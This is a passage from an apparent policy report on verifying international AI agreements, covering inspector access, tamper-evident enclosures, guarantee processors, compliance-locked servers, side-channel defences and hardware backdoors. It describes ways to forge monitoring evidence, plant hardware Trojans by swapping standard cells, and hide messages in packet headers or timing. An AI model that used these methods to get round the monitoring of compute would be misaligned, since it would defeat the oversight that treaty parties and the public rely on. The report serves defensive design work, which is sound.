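Sampling works only if inspectors can enter the building. Inspectors can lose access gradually, as they did in Iran. In March 2026 the IAEA's director general (2026) reported that Iran was still admitting inspectors to facilities unaffected by the attacks of June 2025, but was withholding required reports and denying access elsewhere. By June the IAEA was reporting that it had stopped all field verification in Iran that February.

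The usual answer is to treat the refusal itself as a violation. The IAEA's director general came close to this when he reported that nearly a year without access to previously declared enriched uranium was a matter of both "proliferation concern" and compliance, according to a resolution text from the agency. Treating refusal as a violation puts the burden on the state, but it doesn't establish what happened to the uranium.

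An AI treaty can't allow a year for restoring access, because a forbidden training run could start and finish in that time. The deadline would probably have to be days or weeks.

### Inspectors as spies

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, describe a trade-off between transparency and security, in which states believe that the openness needed to prove compliance makes them less secure. *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes* (2020) argues that even weak security measures can be worthwhile because they give inspectors an excuse to enter nuclear facilities, where informal observations and conversations with staff can be very valuable. A host would have good reason to call some of this spying, so the states' fear is reasonable.

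Cankaya's plan does not let confidential data leave the monitored building, even in encrypted form. The inspecting side's radio and sound sensors send out only an alarm, and both sides check that the sensors work as specified. The host may also insist that each inspection team include people of different backgrounds who watch one another.

Examining a chip reveals less than examining a whole server. An H100's working memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off, so the state could switch off a chosen chip, remove it and hand it over without revealing a model. Storage drives keep their data, so they would have to stay behind. A state might still object to foreigners dismantling a chip of its own secret design. The two sides could dismantle it together in a guarded laboratory on the state's territory, but they might miss tampering that a laboratory elsewhere would find. The Americans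 in Moscow found the bugged typewriters only after taking them home.

Inspectors could also work for the state they are inspecting. Johnston complained in 2014 that the IAEA did no meaningful background checks on its inspectors, which made insider attacks more likely. Mixed teams also help with this, since a state would have to bribe or threaten several people.

### Forged evidence

A state could counterfeit a seal, feed an old recording into a camera's cable or put a picture of an empty aisle in front of the lens. Digital signatures stop only some of these attacks. If the camera signs each frame together with a fresh number from the inspecting side, the inspecting side can detect old footage, but the camera will still produce valid signatures for a staged scene.

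*Protecting Nuclear Safeguards Monitoring Data from Tampering* (Johnston, Timmons and Warner, 2007) argues that seals and standard encryption don't protect monitoring data well enough, especially when an attacker can reach the equipment. It proposes a cipher based partly on a one-time pad, a list of random keys that are each used only once. If the device destroys each key after use, someone who breaks in later won't have the keys needed to rewrite earlier records.

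No single device has to be unforgeable if the state must forge several kinds of evidence that agree. Suppose a seal, a camera and a laboratory examination each have a 50% chance of exposing tampering. If they fail independently, the tampering goes undetected only 12.5% of the time. They won't fail independently if the equipment comes from the same factory or the state has practiced defeating all three together. Inspectors should use equipment from different suppliers and keep some of their methods secret, even though both sides need to know how the installed equipment works.

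### When a cheat pleads malfunction

Innocent explanations are common in nuclear inspections. One inspector told Weichselbraun that when the IAEA's technicians can't verify a seal, "everyone's trying to come up with a credible story". A plant worker may have hit the seal with equipment, or the inspector may have tied the knot badly.

The same problem would be much larger with chips. Suppose that inspectors wrongly suspect tampering in 1% of untouched chips. If they examine 300 chips in an honest state, they have a 95% chance of at least one false alarm. If they examine 300 chips in a state that has altered 1% of its chips, with d at 0.5, they would flag an average of about three untouched chips and 1.5 altered ones, so a flagged chip would more likely be untouched than altered.

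The inspecting side shouldn't treat the first suspicion as a violation. Cankaya warns that an agreement would quickly collapse if it did, and cites the mistaken certainty about Iraq's weapons as an example of acting on ambiguous signs. Testing before the treaty takes effect should establish which faults occur and how often. Inspectors can then dismantle every suspicious chip to tell damage that may be accidental, such as a cracked solder joint, from deliberate tampering, such as a wire that has been cut and rerouted. In this example, that would destroy four or five chips, worth about $135,000 in total.

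Some suspicions will remain unresolved even then, but their number is still evidence. An honest state would expect about three false alarms among 300 chips, and would have only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of ten or more. A government might plausibly explain each of the ten individually, but it would struggle to explain why there were so many. This test detects only fairly large-scale tampering, because one or two extra alarms would look like bad luck.

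A state could also claim that chips it ruined while practising its attacks had malfunctioned. The treaty can require it to keep every failed chip for inspection. If it reports 1,000 failures, it has to produce 1,000 dead chips, and inspectors can take apart a random sample of those too.

Clear evidence doesn't guarantee a predictable response either. Weichselbraun describes how Iran openly removed IAEA seals from centrifuge equipment in 2004. The agency said this left its monitoring ineffective, but there was little outcry. In 2005 Iran broke seals at another plant while the agency's monitoring continued unhindered, and this time the agency's board found it in non-compliance. By then the seals were part of a deal with Britain, France and Germany, so breaking them looked like a broken promise. An AI treaty should therefore specify the consequences of each finding in advance, so that the response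 depends less on current politics.

### Smuggled chips and their declared buyers

Inspectors need a list of chips to sample at random. They have no such list for an undeclared data centre, so they have no chance of selecting a smuggled chip there, however large the sample or good the seal. The last place they might find evidence is the declared buyer's site, where they can find only that the chip is missing.

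That kind of audit needs far fewer examinations than a search for tampering, because smugglers divert a large share of what they buy. At Megaspeed, roughly 37% of the imported GPUs were unaccounted for. An auditor who picked ten chips at random from the list of sales and asked to see them would have had a 99% chance of choosing at least one of the missing ones. The auditor must take the sample from the seller's records, since a buyer could leave missing chips out of its own inventory.

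Auditors would expose dummy servers by visiting unannounced and having each chip they choose sign a message. They should also inspect the signing chip's package and seal in person, in case another machine is answering with a copied key. If a company has several sites, auditors can visit them on the same day to prevent it from driving the same chips from one to the next.

A failed audit can stop the next shipment and lead investigators to the people behind a front company, but it won't recover the chips or stop them from working. Smugglers can also abandon the company before an auditor arrives, so the first visit should come within weeks of delivery, while the buyer still wants to order more.

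## Enclosing servers, racks and rooms instead of chips

A seal or tamper-detecting enclosure can go around something much larger than a chip. Petrie and Aarne consider boundaries around a chip, a circuit board, a server tray and a rack, and add that the "secure enclosure" could even be an entire data centre. A larger enclosure is easier to cool and to add to existing hardware. But it contains more parts that break, so people have to open it more often, and anyone who gets inside can reach more chips.

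### Five places to draw the boundary

The table uses Nvidia's NVL72 rack as its example. The rack holds 72 Blackwell chips in trays of four, with separate trays of switches that connect all 72 chips to one another.

| Boundary | An attacker outside can reach | An attacker inside can reach | Heat and cables | Who opens it | Existing chips? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die | Memory and every connection that leaves the silicon | Keys and circuits, with probes or an ion beam | All heat crosses the barrier itself | Nobody | No |
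| Circuit board | Connectors and cables to other boards | Wiring between chips, processor and power parts | Coolant and a few connectors pass through | The manufacturer's repair depot | Perhaps, with a cover made for that board |
| Server tray | Network, power and chip-to-chip cables | Four chips, their processors and network cards | Coolant pipes and cables pass through | Authorised technicians | Yes, in principle |
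| Rack | Cables to other racks, power and coolant lines | All 72 chips and the links between them | A few large pipes and cables pass through | Technicians with a witness | Yes, in principle |
| Guarded room | Fibre, power and water lines at the walls | Any machine the guards let him touch | The building's normal cooling and cabling | Staff, every day, under watch | Yes |

Heat is a much smaller problem at the rack than at the chip. At 1,200 watts each, 72 chips produce about 86 kilowatts of heat. About two litres of water a second can carry that away while warming by 10 degrees, and an ordinary pipe can handle that flow.

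The boundary also determines how much data needs encrypting, because an attacker can read or alter whatever crosses it in the clear. According to Petrie and Aarne, an H100 exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes a second with its memory, 900 with neighbouring chips and 128 with the wider network. They allow 75 operations to encrypt each byte, and the chip can perform 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple operations a second. Encrypting the traffic between neighbouring chips would therefore take

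900 × 10⁹ × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 3%

of the chip's computing power. Encrypting the memory traffic would take about 11%, and the network traffic about 0.5%. A boundary around the die alone leaves the memory outside, so it incurs the highest cost. In an NVL72, the links between neighbouring chips leave the tray but stay within the rack, so a rack boundary incurs only the lowest.

A boundary around the AI chip alone would also leave the server's main processor exposed to the memory attacks of 2025, while one around the whole server would cover both the chip and the processor. Designers can also put one boundary inside another. Petrie and Aarne point out that an attacker who needs an ion beam to alter a chip must first get the tool past any larger enclosure around it.

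### How often technicians would open it

Suppose a state has 100,000 chips and 6% of them fail each year. Technicians then have to replace about 6,000 chips a year, or 16 a day. The size of the enclosure doesn't change that number, but it determines how many other chips each repair exposes.

| Enclosure | Number needed | Openings a year, each | Chips exposed per opening | Openings that expose 5,000 chips |
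|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chip | 100,000 | 0.06 | 1 | 5,000 |
| Tray of 4 | 25,000 | 0.24 | 4 | 1,250 |
| Rack of 72 | about 1,390 | 4.3 | 72 | 70 |
| Eight racks | about 174 | 35 | 576 | 9 |

Repair visits are the weak point of a large enclosure, however strong its walls are. A state would need about 76 days of ordinary repairs to gain access to 5,000 chips if trays were sealed, but less than five days if whole racks were sealed. A technician couldn't rewire a rack's 72 chips during one visit, but might have time to swap in trays that a laboratory had altered beforehand.

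The 6% figure is plausible but could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more. Meta's Llama 3 training run gives a rough upper limit. Confirmed hardware problems caused at most 363 of its 466 interruptions, a rate of about 15 per 100 chips per year. This count includes faults in other components, and a restart may have fixed some of them without anyone opening a machine.

One way to avoid repairs is to seal in spare chips and leave broken ones in place. At a failure rate of 6% a year, 78% of chips would still work after four years, so an owner who wanted 72 working chips at the end would have to start with about 92, or 28% more, even if no pump, switch or power supply failed. At 1% a year, the spares would add only about 4%. Petrie and Aarne suggest as a rough guide that developers might accept an extra cost of 1–2% in ordinary conditions, 5% to satisfy regulations and 20% with strong political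 backing. Spares would be easier to use in an NVL72, where every chip connects through central switches, than in Google's grid-like clusters, where one dead chip disrupts the routes between others.

A cheaper arrangement would be to put sealed trays inside a watched rack. When a chip failed, a technician could replace its whole tray with a sealed one while an inspector was present. The two sides could open the broken tray later in a joint workshop. Each repair would expose four chips instead of 72, and nobody would have to rush to open the tray while a training run waited.

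### A checking processor inside the enclosure

An enclosure can protect a device that reports what the chips are doing. In Petrie and Aarne's flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, that device is the *guarantee processor*. If the owner has kept the agreed rules, it signs a certificate of compliance without revealing the owner's models or code. Ideally it would be powerful enough to recheck the work of one of a Blackwell chip's 192 computing units, so it could be much smaller and simpler than an AI chip and easier for outsiders to examine.

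The guarantee processor needs to be able to observe the work well. Small control processors on the AI chip itself can observe it best, but their designs are mostly proprietary. The server's management module is easy to replace, but the main flow of data doesn't pass through it, so an attacker might feed it false readings. Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the most promising choice for outside developers. It handles traffic between servers and can read the AI chips' memory. Amazon already fits its own cards in NVL72 systems.

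They call a component that data must pass through on its way in or out an *interlock*. It lets the guarantee processor treat the AI chip as a sealed box whose inner workings nobody has to trust. Their design for counting the operations behind a model shows how this would work:

1. The owner switches every AI chip off and on to clear its memory. Each interlock gives itself a new identity and starts a count at zero.
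2. When a chip sends data to another, its interlock attaches a log that lists every chip whose work could have influenced the data, with the number of operations each had performed.
3. The receiving interlock merges this log with its own. If both list the same chip, it keeps the higher number.
4. When a finished model leaves the cluster, the total in its log is the largest number of operations that could have contributed to it.

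The separate entries prevent double counting. If one chip performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second, which performs 1,000 and sends it back, the true total is 3,000. A single running total could count the first chip's 2,000 twice and reach 5,000. Petrie and Aarne calculate that a log covering a million chips would take up only about 30 megabytes.

An owner could try to cheat by taking out a half-trained model and bringing it back later as ordinary data. The interlock could refuse any large outside file unless an auditor had vouched for it or had recorded its hash months earlier. If each run could use at most 10²⁶ operations and outside data had to wait three months, training a model with 10²⁷ operations would take about 30 months.

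Monitoring at the network card could miss the intermediate results of a job that fits in one NVL72 rack, because the rack's 72 chips exchange data through their own switches. Baker and colleagues warn that monitoring farther from the chips captures less of the work, although tapping the chip-to-chip links would mean redesigning some of the most advanced parts of the machine. A training run across thousands of chips would still have to send data through the network cards many times. The counts also depend on an accurate figure for each chip's own operations. Petrie and Aarne suggest getting this from the chip's built-in counters, its program code or its power use, but a hostile owner might be able to falsify the built-in counters through the firmware.

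Petrie and Aarne estimate that building all this would cost $10 million to $100 million. Adapting existing methods into a tamper-evident enclosure would take 2 to 10 person-years, and the enclosure could be ready within one to three years. Designing the guarantee processor would take 10 to 40 person-years. They wanted flexHEGs ready for large-scale use by 2027. Baker and colleagues report $4.1 million of grants for flexHEG research in 2024, and an expected $2 million to $10 million in 2025 for chip-based mechanisms of all kinds. With funding near the bottom of Petrie and Aarne's cost range, the 2027 target looks very optimistic. Building the processor into new AI chips would be slower still, since they estimate that such chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier development.

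### Servers that refuse forbidden work

A flexHEG could also control the chips instead of only reporting on them. Baker and colleagues describe a *compliance-locked* server, which won't run work that breaks the rules. The enclosure surrounds the whole server. Separate devices measure the server's network traffic or power use to determine whether the work is allowed. This design doesn't rely on the AI chip's own security features, which its designers had to fit around the goal of speed.

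Compliance-locked servers are meant to deal with data centres that inspectors don't know about. If a state moved the servers to a secret building, they would still block forbidden work. If they also needed regular licences, they would stop working altogether unless the state declared them.

An enclosure protects only servers that someone has already locked inside it. The inspecting side would first have to find the chip factories and older data centres, so a state with an undeclared stock of ordinary chips could keep those chips out of the scheme. An enclosure in a secret building would have to withstand a state laboratory with no other protection, which is the hardest test it can face. Baker and colleagues list tamper-proof server enclosures among the problems that still need research, and note that even devices built solely for security have a poor record against researchers.

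The lock would let whoever issued the licences shut down another country's AI. Baker and colleagues propose a milder version in which a few of the inspected state's own chips would approve the licences while the inspecting side monitored all communication with those chips. The inspecting side would learn about every licensed server but could not switch any off. The inspected state could keep spare licensing chips in secure storage in case someone sabotaged the first set.

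### Products and company claims

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the feasibility of tamper-proof chips as medium and estimates that they are one to five years away. It includes in this category enclosures that destroy the chip if someone breaks in. It adds that some approaches might work on existing chips if someone had temporary access to fit them. Its sources include TamperSec, a company that makes enclosures for AI hardware.

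In a hiring post on LessWrong, jonathan h says that TamperSec's product prevents nanometre-scale modifications to AI chips and stops attackers from disabling on-chip governance mechanisms. The advertised engineering job includes designing sensor layers and conductive traces, so the enclosure presumably detects damage much as older security meshes do. In a comment, jonathan h argues that gallium ion beams can edit features as small as about 7 nanometres, which is fine enough to modify an H100. If so, small features protect leading chips less than Petrie's off-switch paper suggests. However, TamperSec has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and jonathan h got the size of the H100's smallest features from an AI model.

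*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) also mentions tamper-proof enclosures for AI chips, but the source it cites, Happel (2026), is TamperSec's website, so it adds no independent evidence that the product works. Before a treaty could rely on these enclosures, an independent team would have to attack a batch of them and publish the cost.

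Complete sealed servers are already sold for other uses. HashiCorp's *Private Machines*, a page about a business partner, describes the ENFORCER SRX1 as the first cloud-ready server with a FIPS 140-2 Level 4 certificate. The page claims that unauthorised people can't reach the data or computation "even with physical access and even when compelled". A certificate at this level is better evidence than a hiring post, but Level 4 requires only that the device erase its secrets. A server for ordinary cloud software also produces far less heat than one with several 1,200-watt chips.

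### Relying on a watched building

Because Cankaya doesn't expect unattended hardware to resist a top state, the plan assumes that cameras, sensors or vetted guards will watch the equipment as long as it is in use. Guards and inspectors would check that devices were in the right places with the right cables, and wouldn't have to search the silicon for tiny changes.

Enclosures suit the hardware that states already own. Cankaya wants a system that can be installed in existing data centres within weeks or months and costs less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%. For 100,000 H100s, those limits are $300 million and $30 million. Guards would use little of that budget. Staffing ten posts round the clock takes at least 42 people working 40 hours a week. If each person cost $200,000 a year (an invented figure), the guards would cost $8.4 million a year.

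Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues draw the boundary around the whole data centre and use network taps to record a hash of everything that crosses it. Their design aims to stop the results of secret work from getting out unrecorded, but doesn't directly prevent the work itself. It also assumes that the building is physically monitored. That is a large assumption, since someone could carry a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, out of the building on a memory stick.

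A hidden transmitter could also send data through the walls. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) surveys experiments in which sound carried 17 million bits a second through 6 centimetres of steel, and radio emissions from ordinary memory chips carried 100,000 bits a second through a concrete wall. Its example defence is a sheet-metal enclosure around eight racks, with doors for maintenance. Cables, water and air pass through channels with at least two right-angled bends. Inside, a jammer drowns out weak radio signals and a sensor detects strong ones. Inspectors make unannounced searches for hidden transmitters, and guards protect the system from tampering.

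MIRI estimates that the parts would cost less than 1% of the price of the cluster, because the design tolerates leaks of a few thousand bits a second instead of trying to stop them all. At 5,000 bits a second, copying out a 70-billion-parameter model would take more than three years. But the same leak could carry 54 megabytes a day, or roughly nine million words of English text. The design would therefore do much more to stop a state from moving a forbidden model than from secretly using a permitted one to write propaganda. The design comes from a three-week study and nobody has built it yet, so its cost and performance are only estimates.

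Guarding a building works only while the host state consents. If the state expels the guards, the inspecting side learns of it at once, but nothing in the building stops the chips from working. With compliance-locked servers, the state would at least have to break the servers' enclosures before it could use the chips.

*Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) proposes combining two kinds of evidence. Chips would sign reports about their identity and software, while tamper-evident cameras and entry records, which outsiders could inspect, would show who had been near them. To escape detection, a forged report would have to agree with the footage. Aarne expects some companies to want such data centres even without a treaty, because the companies could prove to customers and regulators that they were following security rules. Much of the technology exists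 as separate components, but nobody has yet written the standards that a law or treaty could refer to.

### Buildings designed to keep thieves out

Protecting AI models from foreign spies is already a reason to build highly secure data centres. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a design for running trained models that is meant to prevent even the most capable states from stealing them. The design divides the system into separate compartments and uses data diodes, which let information travel in only one direction. Designers would use mathematical proofs to check the most important components. RAND says builders could start now with proven technology, but it recommends these centres mainly for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because their software is fixed and few people can enter or connect to them.

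For this level of protection, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for entry vestibules that stop one person from following another in, shielding against radio leaks, and shielded rack enclosures. The AI chips that handle protected models would run only signed code.

A treaty could reuse much of this. Fixed software would leave inspectors with less to check, and a room with one controlled entrance is easier to watch. But both designs protect the owner's models from outsiders. The owner chooses the software, holds the signing keys and employs the guards, which is a problem if the owner is the one cheating. A treaty would have to give the inspecting side a share in all three jobs, and a state that had built a facility to keep out foreign spies might be especially reluctant to let foreign inspectors work inside it.

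Baker and colleagues suggest sharing control of a smaller building. In their "trusted cluster", the inspecting side supplies and guards the computers that test the state's declarations. The inspected state controls the surrounding room, blocks radio signals and searches people as they leave, so neither side has to trust the other with both jobs. This seems practical for a small testing site but would be harder to run in a data centre with 16 repairs a day.

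### A sealed server in a smuggler's hands

A guarded room can't protect a chip that has left it, and any guards where a smuggled chip ends up, in Shenzhen for example, would work for the buyer. Trustworthy guards at the licensed site might stop some chips from leaving, but a front company would hire its own guards or send the servers elsewhere before they reached the site.

In the Super Micro case, the alleged smugglers shipped complete servers to China, so any enclosure fitted at the factory would have gone with the servers. If opening the enclosure erased the keys, the buyer couldn't copy them to fake location checks. If the chips also needed a licence, the buyer would have to defeat the enclosure before using the chips at all.

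One successful attack on a shared enclosure would free every chip inside. At the $10,400 markup in one of the known resale deals, a smuggler could spend up to $41,600 on opening a four-chip tray, or about $750,000 on a 72-chip rack, before the attack used up his profit. To deter him, an enclosure around the rack has to be 72 times as expensive to defeat as one around a single chip. A sealed tray seems the better compromise for exports, because it needs less protection than a rack and is small enough for an honest foreign customer to send back for repair.

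Buyers of smuggled trays would have trouble with repairs too. If 6% of chips fail each year, about 22% of four-chip trays would have at least one dead chip within a year, and the buyer couldn't send a tray to the manufacturer without revealing where it had been. He could keep using the remaining chips, so the trays would lose only some of their value.

The pending US rules are unlikely to lead to sealed servers soon, since Huizenga's text doesn't require physical changes to hardware. If a later rule did, it would protect new exports, but chips that smugglers had already delivered would stay unsealed because nobody could get to them to fit the enclosures.

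## Backdoors: why neither side trusts the other's hardware

A *hardware backdoor* is a function that a designer, supplier or factory employee secretly builds into a chip so that someone can later spy on the chip's user, sabotage the chip or make it give false reports. Engineers often call the altered circuit a hardware Trojan. Seals and enclosures can't protect against a backdoor because they only protect a chip from changes made after it leaves the factory.

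A backdoor is both secret and deliberate. A licence requirement that the buyer knows about isn't a backdoor, even if it lets a foreign government stop the chip from working. An accidental flaw isn't one either, though it can look just like one. Nothing suggests that AMD meant to leave the gap that exposed its processors' root seed, but a company that wanted a backdoor could leave a similar gap on purpose and claim it was a mistake if someone found it.

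### Three uses, and who fears each

| Use | Who might want it | Hiding place | Needs an outside connection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spying | The inspecting side | Monitoring equipment, or AI chips it exports | Yes, to send the data out |
| Remote shutdown | The inspecting side | Monitoring equipment, or AI chips it exports | Yes, unless a timer triggers it |
| False reports of compliance | The inspected state | AI chips or monitoring equipment that it designed or made | No |

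An inspected state would have to let monitoring devices handle traffic from its most valuable AI models. If the inspecting side designed those devices, the state would suspect them of copying the models. If its AI chips also came from abroad, it would worry that the exporter could switch them off in a crisis.

The inspecting side worries about chips that the inspected state designed or made. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) explains that a chip's protected execution area keeps data private and results genuine only if the data centre's operator and the chip's manufacturer don't collude. A cloud customer can usually assume they won't. But Beijing could give orders to both Huawei and a Chinese data centre that used Huawei's chips. China would have the same doubt about Nvidia chips in an American data centre.

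False reporting is probably the hardest use of a backdoor to notice, because the circuit only has to miscount. Cutting a data centre's outside links would stop a chip from leaking data, but not from miscounting.

A backdoor also avoids the per-chip cost of an invasive attack, since a change to the design files goes into every chip made from them. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) shows how small such a change might be. Designers build chips from a library of *standard cells*, small ready-made circuits that each do a simple logical operation. Someone with access to the files could swap one cell for another of the same size, and the factory would make the chips as usual, without anyone else taking part. In layouts of a small open-source processor, Dorschel and colleagues needed to swap only two or three cells to give every program full control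 of the processor. They did not manufacture the altered chips.

### Crypto AG

The best-known precedent is Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to governments. According to Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly became its joint owners on 12 June 1970, and the CIA its sole owner on 30 June 1994. They wanted to control the company's algorithms and, through them, its customers. The University of Warwick's *Operation Rubicon* counts more than 60 customer countries, including Argentina, Egypt, India, Iran and Libya. The agencies had the machines' security weakened and hid their ownership even from the company's employees. The United States used the machines to monitor Iran's leaders during the hostage crisis that began in 1979.

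So two states compromised security equipment at the manufacturer for at least 24 years, while governments with their own intelligence services kept buying it. Customers were wrongly reassured because the company was Swiss, which is a warning for treaty parties that plan to buy their equipment from a neutral country. An employee who swore that the machines were sound may also have believed it.

The Crypto AG case doesn't show that anyone has put a backdoor in an AI chip. Crypto AG was a single company, and its secret owners could direct the design. A backdoor in an Nvidia chip would have to get past many more engineers, as well as TSMC, unless it was as small as a few swapped cells. The CIA and the BND wanted only to listen, so the operation is weak evidence of how well a state could hide a shutdown function or a false count.

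### The H20 dispute

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over what it called "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, an AI chip meant for the Chinese market. The Trump administration had allowed H20 sales to resume about two weeks earlier, according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*. TRT World reports that the regulator said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips contain mature technology for tracking, location and remote shutdown. The regulator also cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking, which Quartz's *China questions Nvidia over fears of security risks with its H20 chip* links to the Chip Security Act.

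Nvidia denied it the same day. In August the company went further, writing in a blog post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, wrote the post, according to Gülen (2025) in *Nvidia denies H20 AI chip “back doors” for China*.

None of this settles whether the H20 has a backdoor. The regulator's public statement relied on American lawmakers and unnamed experts, and cited no test of a chip. A summons is also a mild step. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* explains that Chinese law doesn't normally count it as a penalty. Beijing wants its companies to buy Chinese technology, so it had a reason to cast doubt on the H20 whether or not it believed the accusation. Nvidia's denial is weak evidence too, because a company that had built in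 a backdoor would deny it, and an honest company might not know about a change made at the factory.

The tracking part of the accusation has since become more plausible, because Nvidia now requires cloud companies abroad to run its tracking software. But Nvidia announced that software publicly, so it isn't a backdoor, and it isn't evidence of a hidden way to shut chips down.

The dispute shows how easily a measure against smugglers can alarm a state. The Chip Security Act was still only a bill when China's regulator used it to question a chip that Nvidia could legally sell.

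### Why smugglers don't raise this problem

Export controls don't require the consent of banned buyers. The United States and Nvidia decide which security features go into the chip. If a buyer in Shenzhen suspects that a smuggled H100 will reveal its location, the chip is worth less to him, which helps enforcement.

Smugglers don't design AI chips. Even the co-founder charged in the Super Micro case had no control over the circuits in Nvidia's chips. American officials therefore need to trust only Nvidia and its suppliers, most of which are in friendly countries.

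Lawful foreign customers have to accept a chip that they can't examine, and Nvidia would lose sales if some bought from someone else, as they may. An unconvinced state can refuse to sign a treaty.

### Comparing a chip with its design

If the designer publishes the design, engineers from both sides can search it for backdoors before anyone makes the chip. Baker and colleagues want open, heavily reviewed designs for the parts that handle secure boot, confidential computing and tamper protection. Chip companies would build these parts into leading AI chips, so Nvidia would not have to publish the design of a whole chip.

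A published design also gives inspectors something to compare the finished chip with. *COVERT* (Hasan, Paria and colleagues, 2026) explains that most ways of finding Trojans don't work on ordinary commercial chips because the buyer has no trusted reference copy. But a clean design doesn't prove that the factory followed it. Baker and colleagues list checking a scanned layout against the design code among the unsolved problems.

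Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* describes how a team tried a version of this on real chips. The team took thousands of electron microscope images of four chips, with features of 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. They couldn't alter the finished chips, so one member made 40 small changes to the design files instead. Software then compared the images with the design files and found 37 of the 40 changes. All three that it missed were on the 28-nanometre chip. It also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells.

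Dorschel and colleagues, working from the same images, wrote software that found all the original changes. But they also considered which cells a knowledgeable attacker would choose, and in every library they found cells that do different things but look the same, or almost the same, under the microscope. Often the two cells give exactly opposite outputs. The 28-nanometre library had five pairs that their method couldn't tell apart. They conclude that the similarity comes mostly from the libraries, so sharper images alone may not help. Designers of critical chips can avoid the look-alike cells with little overhead, but someone has to check each library first.

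AI chips would be much harder to check this way than the Bochum chips. At the Bochum rate of false alarms, checking an H100's 80 billion transistors would produce about 2.7 million false alarms. This assumes an average of ten transistors per cell, a rough guess that ignores how much of the chip is memory. Some Trojans don't change the layout at all. Cankaya mentions an experiment that altered only the impurities that give silicon its electrical properties, a change that is nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope. Dorschel and colleagues say special imaging can reveal some such changes but would be expensive to use across a whole chip.

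Imaging at this level destroys the chip, so inspectors can use it only on a sample. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) suggests screening every chip by its power use and saving the slow laboratory work for the few with unusual readings. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) warns that a few clean chips don't clear a whole batch, since the factory may have altered only part of the batch. A large enough random sample can make it likely that inspectors will examine an altered chip, but they will still miss any alteration the laboratory can't recognise.

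### Watching production and designing together

Inspectors could instead watch the chips being made. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviews the available checks from design to production and finds that no single one gives enough protection. It recommends combining several, applying the strictest to the most critical chips, and having neutral third parties carry out the checks so that factories needn't reveal their secrets to a rival. This is sensible, but one person with access to the design files could swap a cell, so inspectors would have to monitor those files as closely as production. Both sides would also have to agree on who counts as neutral. Crypto AG's customers presumably thought it was neutral because it was Swiss, but the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned it.

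Designers can try to leave no room in a chip's layout for a Trojan. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest in which four teams, with 23 designers in total, strengthened layouts for a 7-nanometre process while three experts tried to insert Trojans. Even the best layouts had some weaknesses that the attackers could exploit.

The two sides could also develop a device together. Cankaya cites CIVET, a system for examining nuclear warheads that runs jointly developed software on simple hardware and shows inspectors only a pass or a fail. Joint work lets each side see every part of the design, but it also lets either side argue for a feature that it secretly knows how to exploit. Such a feature is much easier to spot in a simple device than in an AI chip.

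### Processors from before the motive existed

Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, avoid modern chips in a device for inspecting warheads. Inspectors want to confirm that a warhead is genuine from the radiation it gives off, without learning its design, so the device must show only the answer. Earlier designs had not won wide acceptance because nobody could demonstrate that they had no hidden switches.

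Kütt and Glaser built their prototype around the 6502, a processor from the 1970s with about 4,200 transistors. Its designers never imagined its use for sensitive measurements, so they had no reason to add a backdoor for that purpose. Its features are 8 microns across, nearly 300 times the size of those on the Bochum team's smallest chip. An ordinary microscope should be enough to expose a modern fake in an old package.

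The idea doesn't work for AI chips, which have about 19 million times as many transistors. An old processor is also too slow to monitor their traffic. A 100-gigabit network link carries 12.5 billion bytes a second, and the original 6502 ran at roughly a million clock cycles a second, so it would have to process 12,500 bytes per cycle. Such a processor could still do small, slow jobs for a treaty, such as reading a seal or comparing two hashes.

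### Cankaya's system: no chip that both sides must trust

Cankaya advises researchers to stop trying to build processors that two rival states would both trust. Under this plan, each side trusts only its own small devices, and the other side checks each device's output. The only parts that both sides must accept contain no computing logic, which leaves far less room to hide a backdoor. The main one is the optical splitter, which copies the light in one glass fibre into two. In the simplest kind, the glass cores of the fibres are fused together, and an inspector can examine the join with a microscope. The other parts are one-way links, called data diodes, and the enclosures that stop anyone from bypassing the wires. If inspectors need to take one of these parts to a laboratory, a spare can replace it at once.

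The first half of the system records what enters and leaves the data centre. Cankaya and colleagues describe a gateway for this:

1. All the data centre's outside links pass through the gateway. Network data travels in packets, and each packet has a header with details such as an address and a sequence number. Some of these values are arbitrary, so the state could use them to smuggle out a message. The gateway overwrites them with random numbers.
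2. Neither side may choose those numbers, since whoever did could hide a message in them. The two sides' devices therefore generate them jointly, by the same exchange of secret numbers that could decide which chips to inspect. Both sides watch the gateway's output to check that it used the result.
3. The gateway holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between packets could also carry a message.
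4. The inspecting side's device hashes the contents of the packets and sends only the hashes out of the building. A splitter gives the inspected state an exact copy of what leaves. The state calculates the same hashes from its own record of the traffic, so it would notice if the device sent anything else.
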